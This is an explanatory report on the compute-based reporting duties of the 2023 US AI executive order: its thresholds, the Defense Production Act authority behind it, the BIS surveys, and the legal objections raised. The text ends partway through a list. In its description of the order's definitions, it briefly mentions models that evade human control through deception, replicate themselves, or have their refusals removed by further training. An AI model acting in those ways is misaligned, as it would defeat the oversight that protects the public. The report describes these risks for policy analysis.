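# Compute reporting duties under Executive Order 14110, and why they did not bind federal agencies

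## Background: measuring training compute and the government's power to demand information

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence. One part instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of very large AI models and holders of very large computing clusters to report to the federal government. The duties applied to companies, universities and individuals, but not to federal agencies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had turned the instruction into a permanent regulation.

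Whether a developer had to report depended on how much compute a training run used. The government's power to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, rather than from a law about AI.

### Training compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines it this way and includes operations on both integers and floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), because most training now uses floating-point numbers but may not always do so. Chips commonly multiply and add in a single step,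 D = A × B + C, and counting that step as one operation or two can change the total by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the reporting scheme, specified in the Federal Register (2024) that it counts as two.

For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of input, engineers use a simple approximation:

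training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters are counted. It is accurate enough for planning, and a developer can do the calculation before training starts.

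A total of this kind differs from a rate, which is the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the quantity of floating-point operations and FLOPS for the speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at that speed. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives the training compute. The order's threshold was a total of 10²⁶ operations for most models and a rate of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. A cluster running at exactly that rate would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. In practice it would take longer, because no real training run keeps hardware at its theoretical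 maximum.

There is less agreement on what to include in the total. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent and downstream developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be a heavy burden. A recital in the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters because small additions of compute can have large effects. Heim and Koessler also report estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

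### Compute as a trigger for regulation, and the case against it

Regulators wanted a test that companies could use early, and without dispute, to determine whether a rule applied to them. Training compute met that need better than the alternatives. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer must plan its compute in advance because a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer cannot easily evade the rule by using less compute, because with a given training method, less compute generally produces a weaker model.

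Cost also limited how many companies reached the reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the hardware for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10²⁵. These figures assume a rental price that they admit is optimistic, and they exclude staff and experiments. Few organisations spend that much. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

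The main weakness of compute as a measure is that it is a stand-in for risk, which is what regulators care about. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task (researchers call this regularity a scaling law), lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. All three relationships are loose, so Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. They propose using it to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then using better but costlier tests to decide what a developer must do about those models.

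That defence suits a reporting duty fairly well, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses only some staff time on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, since the government receives no report on a model below the threshold, and recent criticism has mostly concerned this problem. Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in 2024 that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her with approval and adds that distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce comparable abilities with much less compute.

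A further difficulty is that developers can now improve a model's performance after training has finished. "Reasoning" models use extra compute at inference, working through a problem at length before they answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in February 2025 that the European threshold might miss the real source of such models' abilities unless the phrase "used for training" was read quite broadly. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's concentration on post-training. This is good evidence that a newer model need not rank higher on the regulators' measure, but weaker evidence that the measure is obsolete, because Epoch AI counted only the final training run, thought the total compute for developing GPT-5 had probably gone up, and expected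 OpenAI to return to bigger runs.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if whatever people can train below the threshold stays harmless. Techniques that spread one training run over many small sites would undo the first condition. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) questions the second. He suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari still keeps the thresholds as a first screen, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* had defended them in June 2025 as a pragmatic proxy, provided that regulators could revise them quickly. Hooker's objection is more fundamental, but most of this literature is about what to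 add to a compute threshold, not whether to have one.

### What the Defense Production Act is for

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and has amended it many times since. According to its current declaration of policy, national security depends on the ability of domestic industry to supply the national defense and to cope with wars, disasters and terrorism. Three of the original seven titles survive. Title I lets the President allocate materials and require suppliers to fill defense contracts before other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and other support to expand productive capacity. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the power to collect information.

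The statute defines "national defense" broadly to cover military and energy production, military or critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and any directly related activity. The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress found that the industrial capacity that supports the military depends on the overall competitiveness of the American economy. BIS relied on that finding in 2024 to explain why a defense statute could apply to developers of commercial AI models.

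### Section 705

Section 705 of the DPA authorizes the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS's survey rules extend the term "person" to federal agencies. The President may require reports and the keeping of records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. These steps must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, but the section leaves that judgment to the President's discretion. In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that the power includes gathering information for industry studies, which assess whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department had been running such studies since the mid-1980s, so the amendment gave an existing practice explicit statutory support.

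Before the government uses this power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. These conditions govern how officials prepare a request, but do not limit which kinds of industry they may study.

If a person defies a subpoena, the President can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to do what the section requires also commits a crime and faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run, so the court order and the threat of prison are the stronger incentives to comply.

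If the President deems information obtained under section 705 confidential, or the person who supplied it requests confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a respondent who wilfully refuses to answer. The public therefore does not ordinarily learn what the government finds out through a section 705 inquiry, even about a technology of great public interest.

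### From the President to BIS

The statute names only the President, but the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates the work to agencies. Section 104(d) of the order assigns the industry analyses to the Secretary of Commerce, in cooperation with the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and other agencies. Section 802 delegates the President's title VII powers, including section 705, to the heads of agencies that carry out functions under the Act, and lets them delegate further. The Secretary of Commerce re-delegated the authority to BIS, which is headed by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security.

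The legal basis for using subpoenas in the industry analyses is a little uncertain. Executive Order 13603 ties subpoenas to contract priorities, the expansion of production and a few other functions, but not expressly to these analyses. However, the list is not exhaustive, and BIS asserts in its regulations that it can use subpoenas for its surveys.

This chain of delegation does not depend on the 2023 order, so it survived that order's revocation. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls Executive Order 13603 the government's longstanding "operating manual" for the DPA. President Trump amended that order on 13 March 2026, but the change concerns a power over domestic energy supplies that Commerce now shares with the Department of Energy (reproduced in vLex, *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*).

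### An ordinary industrial-base survey

BIS set out its procedure in a rule that created part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (Federal Register, 2015). A study normally begins when another part of the government, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks for one. BIS sets the scope and checks that it cannot get the data elsewhere. The Office of Management and Budget reviews the questionnaire. BIS and the requesting agency then choose the recipients, which may include manufacturers, universities, non-profits and suppliers several steps removed from the finished product.

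Each recipient gets a letter with a deadline and fills in an electronic form on topics such as its employees, suppliers, customers, finances and research. A responsible official certifies the answers. BIS can send back an incomplete response, and it treats totals as inadequate where it asked for details. It may excuse a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has nothing to do with the subject, has been in business for less than a year, or closed more than a year ago. It also has some discretion to excuse recipients in other hard cases. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a recipient from responding, and a request for more time does not suspend the deadline.

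The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every response as confidential. For its survey of the American space industry, for example, BIS released data only in aggregate and told firms that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to their individual answers.

In 2015 BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises", snapshots of a sector at a given moment. The order of 2023 asked for something else, information "on an ongoing basis", and the instruments that followed moved from the first model towards the second:

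- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed the order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the relevant kind.
- 11 September 2024: BIS published a proposed rule that would have required reports every quarter.
- 11 October 2024: The period for public comment closed.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked the order. BIS had issued no final rule, and in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, part 702 ends at section 702.6, without the section 702.7 that the proposal would have added.

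## The October 2023 order: who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duties on companies within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. Nobody outside the government owed a report until Commerce acted. The section cites the Defense Production Act (DPA) and gives its aim as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The word "availability" connects the duties to that statute, which is about industrial supply, although most of the information the order required concerns safety and security.

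Section 4.2(a) imposes one reporting duty on developers of models and another on holders of computing clusters. Developers must report far more information.

### Developers of large models

Under subsection (a)(i), Commerce had to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The reports had to cover training, model weights and safety tests.

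A company had to describe its current and planned training activities, so the duty could apply before it had trained anything. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures it used to protect the training process from sophisticated threats, such as an intruder who alters the training data to plant a hidden flaw.

The company had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them. Model weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The owner and the possessor may be different companies, for instance when a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines.

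The safety tests in question are red-team tests, in which testers attack a system in order to find its flaws. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for such tests within 270 days, or by late July 2024. Companies would then report how their models had performed in tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. In the meantime they had to report the results of any red-team tests they had already run on the following matters:

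- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself.

The interim rule applied to tests "that the company has conducted". It did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had tested thoroughly had more to disclose than one that had tested nothing. Subsection (a)(i) also did not require companies to hand over model weights or get permission to train or release a model. The government would learn about a dangerous model, but it would need some other legal power to stop it.

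The order does not define "companies". In ordinary usage the word excludes individual researchers and probably public universities. The wording of the duty to report computing clusters supports this narrow reading, because it expressly covers individuals and other organisations as well as companies. On the text alone, a university that trained a very large model did not have to report it, but would have had to report a large enough cluster.

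### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" commonly describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Section 3(k) of the order gives the phrase "dual-use foundation model" a meaning of its own. To qualify, an AI model has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its training data are broad.
- It generally learns by self-supervision, meaning that it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without labels written by people.
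- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The definition introduces these examples with "such as", so other serious risks could count too.

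The definition's final sentence includes models even if their developers provide them to users with technical safeguards that attempt to prevent exploitation of their unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is still a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model could give a useful answer. Without this rule, a developer could have escaped the definition by adding a filter. The rule also fits the definition's reference to easy modification, since a person who has the weights can often remove a model's refusals with a little more training.

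The definition of a dual-use foundation model is an awkward trigger for reports because it depends partly on performance, while the duty to report begins when a company intends to develop a model, before there is any performance to test. The definition's minimum size, "tens of billions" of parameters, is also imprecise. The order dealt with these problems by covering "potential" dual-use foundation models and supplying numerical thresholds.

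### The interim thresholds for models

Subsection (b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, developers had to report on any model trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

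The approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives a sense of the general threshold. For a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²):

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens

The developer would reach the compute threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, would have needed about 41 trillion. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training that model actually took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters, which arguably meets the definition's size condition, would need more than 800 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore excluded almost every model near the bottom of the definition's size range.

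The order does not make clear whether a model above 10²⁶ operations also had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Subsection (a)(i) is about dual-use foundation models, but subsection (b) applies the duties to "any model" above the threshold. The separate threshold for biological models suggests that exceeding a threshold was enough. Many models of protein sequences would be too specialised to meet the definition's requirement of broad applicability, so a separate threshold for them would achieve little if the whole definition still applied. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* likewise treats every developer above 10²³ operations on primarily biological sequence data as subject to the reporting duties.

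That threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the units of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of such data. A developer with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, could train it in about three days. The lower threshold fits the definition's concern about biological weapons, since a specialised model might pose that risk at a much smaller size. It would have been unworkable as a general rule for frontier models, because by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models of all kinds that had probably exceeded 10²³ operations.

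The order does not define "primarily". A general model whose training data included a large minority of biological sequences would be subject to the 10²⁶ threshold, even if it learned as much biology as a specialised model above the 10²³ threshold. Epoch AI's study of biological sequence models also pointed to potential regulatory gaps.

The order also left some uncertainty about how to count operations. The White House text defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and the usual approximation does not count it, so a literal reading of the order could produce a higher total than an engineer's estimate. Epoch AI raised a larger problem in 2025. If a developer uses a big model to generate training data for a small one, the order does not specify whether the small model's total should include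 the compute that went into the big one.

### Holders of computing clusters

Subsection (a)(ii) applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that bought, built or held a potential large-scale computing cluster. Whether "entities" could include a federal agency depends on the rest of the order and on section 705 of the DPA. Those covered had to report only the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. They did not have to name their customers or describe what the machines were doing.

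Under the interim threshold in subsection (b), a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- The machines stood together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively". If machine A has a link to machine B, and B has one to C, then A and C count as connected even without a direct link.
- The machines had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

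The network condition distinguished a cluster that could work on one model from unrelated servers in the same building. Training spreads a model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and the chips sit idle if the links between them are slow. The single-site condition was easier to avoid, because a company could split its chips between two data centres, each below the limit. In September 2024, BIS proposed changing the definition of a cluster.

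The phrase "for training AI" describes what the machines could do, so a company that used its cluster only to answer customers' queries would still have had to report it if the machines could train a model at the specified rate.

The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each value. Chips work faster at lower precision. The H100 was a leading chip for AI training when President Biden signed the order. Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes list the top speed of its server version, the SXM, as 989.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At that speed, reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 chips. At 8 bits, the speed doubles to 1,978.9 trillion, and about 50,500 chips are enough.

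Nvidia's datasheet lists higher speeds, 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. These are double the ordinary "dense" speeds because they assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips calculations on values that are zero. If the 8-bit sparse figure were taken as the theoretical maximum, about 25,300 chips would reach the threshold. The slower PCIe version of the H100, at dense 16-bit precision, would require about 132,000.

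The order specifies neither precision nor sparsity, so its threshold could correspond to cluster sizes that differ roughly fourfold, even for the SXM chip alone. The 8-bit dense figure probably fits the wording best. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest mode that a developer can use for training, and Nvidia designed the H100 to switch between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation between layers of a model during training. The case for the sparse figure is weaker because it counts operations that the chip skips. Still, lawyers could have disagreed about whether a company with 60,000 H100s had to report.

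A cluster also takes time to reach the threshold for models. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a reasonable planning figure, a cluster rated at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A company with a smaller cluster could still train a reportable model. With 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, it would take about 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The company would then have to report the model but not the cluster.

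### Which models were near the line

No publicly known model appears to have exceeded the general threshold when President Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released at the end of that year, used about half. The threshold therefore applied mainly to the successors of these models.

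The estimates below for some prominent models come from Epoch AI, along with its confidence in each. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are from its 2026 data where its tables differ by edition.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
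| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Training almost certainly began before the revocation. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would have needed about 133 days for the training, and one twice as large about 67. The reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training, so Grok-3 was the kind of project the order was meant to capture.

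For other models, the estimates are too rough to show whether they crossed the threshold. Developers often publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of training data, so Epoch AI infers many totals from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which is hard to reconcile with a compute estimate almost eight times lower. It thought that Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes the threshold. A company would have known its own figure, which is one reason a reporting duty could give the government information that outside researchers could not.

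Direct estimates are scarcer for 2026. Epoch AI's data for that year give no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs have very probably taken place. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, in its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that these were Grace Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100. Even 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the leading models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, but this is one writer's guess.

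Clusters have grown too. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is about seven times the order's reporting threshold at dense 16-bit precision.

In its 2025 study, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario for 2027 gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80. The institute concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The order allowed for a higher threshold, since it directed the Secretary to keep the technical conditions up to date. Raising it would have limited the number of reports, but capable models that need little compute would still have fallen below it. On Epoch AI's index of general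 capability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4, and its estimated training compute is 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's. An American company could have trained a model of that kind without having to report it, because the compute used would have been less than a tenth of the order's threshold.

### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

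Section 4.2(c) created a duty, separate from the reports on models and clusters, that concerned foreign customers who rent computing power from American companies. The order calls these companies providers of Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), which rent out processing, storage and networks over the internet. Commerce had 90 days to propose a regulation requiring providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to the provider, which would pass it on to Commerce.

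President Biden based the cloud providers' duty on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, rather than on the DPA. Subsection (e) authorised the Secretary to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many American sanctions. Under the DPA provisions, developers and cluster holders reported on their own models and clusters, whereas a cloud provider would report on somebody else.

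The interim test for cloud providers was also narrower. A foreign customer's model counted only if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the location, network and speed conditions. Under subsection (b), a company had to report a large model or a large cluster even if it had only one of them. The interim test would therefore not have covered a foreign customer who trained a model for five months on 20,000 H100s, but an American company that did the same would have had to report its model. Section 4.2(c) also had no lower threshold for biological models.

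The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that BIS published on 29 January 2024, combined the new reporting duty with identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The checks had a separate basis in an order that President Trump issued in January 2021. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, providers would have had to run customer identification programmes, certify them every year, and report when they learned of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model of the relevant kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes an example from Commerce in which a foreign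 corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. The provider would have to report the deal if the model met certain technical conditions. The proposal left those conditions to later interpretive rules in the Federal Register. This would let Commerce keep pace with the technology, but providers had to comment on the duty without knowing how many customers it would cover. Commerce accepted comments until 29 April 2024.

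## The January 2024 survey and the dispute over the Defense Production Act

The duty to report first took effect on 26 January 2024, when BIS issued a mandatory survey two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS needed no new regulation because it could use its existing rules on industrial-base surveys.

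Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan the same day at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a DPA survey that would require technology companies to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power and to provide information on their safety tests.

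Three days later, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". This description was loose, because the order did not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. Boak also noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, because NIST had not yet written one. Without a common standard, BIS would have had trouble comparing different companies' results.

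### What is known about the survey

BIS does not appear to have published the questionnaire. In September 2024 it wrote in the Federal Register that the survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)" of the order. The questions presumably covered the training plans, protection of model weights and red-team results listed in the order, but their wording and level of detail are unknown.

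BIS also did not name the survey's recipients or say how many there were. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, refers only to "selected AI companies". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are obvious candidates given the size of their models, but this is a guess. BIS later estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but the number of recipients could be different because BIS also surveyed companies that were only planning a model. In September 2024, BIS believed that the threshold for models still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most recipients probably got the survey because of their plans.

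BIS chose survey recipients because of their models, so the survey was narrower in this respect than the duty it was meant to carry out. The order also covered a university or an individual with a very large cluster but no large model. By BIS's description, neither would have received the survey.

Some companies answered the survey, since BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey". BIS has not disclosed whether any refused, and it seems to have released no findings. The DPA's confidentiality rule explains why BIS has said nothing about individual companies, but it does not fully explain why there is no summary, because BIS has published aggregate data from other surveys. BIS may have published no summary because it regarded the survey as a trial. Its press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*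 (2024), calls it a "pilot survey".

In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to require reports on the most powerful models and large computing clusters. After the proposed rule came out in September, a legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles, concluded that this statement apparently referred to the survey.

### Opposition without a court case

Opposition to the legal basis had begun before companies could have answered the survey. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) reported on 26 January that industry advocates opposed the requirement and that critics considered the use of the DPA executive overreach. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told the outlet that "there's not a national emergency" on AI.

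In November 2023, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, asked Commerce for records showing the department's statutory authority to demand the reports, along with officials' emails that mentioned both AI and the DPA. Commerce did not produce them in time. The foundation's *Complaint* (2024), dated 10 January, asked a federal court in Washington to order their release under the Freedom of Information Act. The suit did not challenge the reporting duty itself.

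No lawsuit against the duty seems to have followed. Bullock plausibly explains that the plaintiff would probably have had to be a developer subject to the duty, and that the leading developers had little interest in suing. When Anthropic and OpenAI commented on the proposed rule in autumn 2024, they asked for changes to its details but accepted mandatory reports in principle. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, complained about the burden of quarterly reports and asked for annual ones, but did not dispute that the DPA authorised them. The legal objections came mostly from politicians and research groups, and no court ruled on them before President Trump revoked the order.

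### Whether the DPA requires an emergency

Senator Rounds' objection was the most common in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put a version of it to Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. He said that Congress had meant the DPA for wartime, the country was not at war, and the developers in question had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles", and listed AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones as the technology of the modern world. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which reproduces the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), fairly complains that she gave examples instead of a legal defense.

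A better answer was available in the statute, since section 705 does not make the power to collect information depend on a war or a declared emergency. Even Mehra (2025), who makes the fullest case against the order in the Mercatus Center paper *Executive Orders on AI*, quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Bullock recounts an earlier objection to peacetime surveys. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives. That was a policy objection, and Congress took the opposite view in 2003 when it wrote industry studies into the section.

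Critics also complained that the duty applied to companies that sold nothing to the government. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) called this use of the Act unprecedented. But section 705 covers "any person", and the Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys firms several steps removed from a defense contract. It also announced a section 705 survey on how critical American industries use older types of chip made by Chinese companies. In 2021, during a global chip shortage, Raimondo sent companies a voluntary questionnaire about their semiconductor supplies and warned that she might invoke the Act if they did not respond (Fortune, 2021). Critics can reply that the chip shortage had stopped American car factories, whereas nobody had identified a shortage of AI models.

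### Production, safety and national defense

That reply leads to a more serious objection about the purpose of the DPA. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in a letter to a House subcommittee on behalf of Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argued that presidents had come to use the Act for non-defense purposes and as a way around bad policies. Mehra bases her version of this argument on the text. Section 705 authorises requests that are necessary or appropriate to the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, so on her reading every request must serve the Act's purpose of keeping defense goods and services available. She reviews the Act's history, from metals in the Korean War to ventilators in the pandemic, and finds that presidents normally used it to deal with a tangible shortage. She also thinks that President Trump went too far when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open, so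 her criticism is not limited to one party.

The limit Mehra identifies is real, but it probably does not rule out the survey. Most of her examples concern the power to direct or fund production, which a government uses after it has found a problem. Officials can hardly know whether American industry lacks some capacity before they survey it, and the 2003 amendment authorises studies of industry's capabilities without requiring a known shortage. According to Bullock, BIS had already surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

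BIS made its own case in the preamble to the proposed rule, the explanation that precedes the legal text. It appeared in the Federal Register nearly eight months after the survey. BIS began with products that already contain AI. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use it to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar use it to remove noise from signals, and cybersecurity firms use it to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. Since other countries were working to build such models into their defenses, American suppliers would have to do so as well. BIS concluded that the government needed several kinds of information:

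- It had to know how many American companies were developing the models, were planning to, or had enough hardware to do so. It could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model.
- It had to know how companies trained and tested their models, because an unreliable model could cause injury or death in military use.
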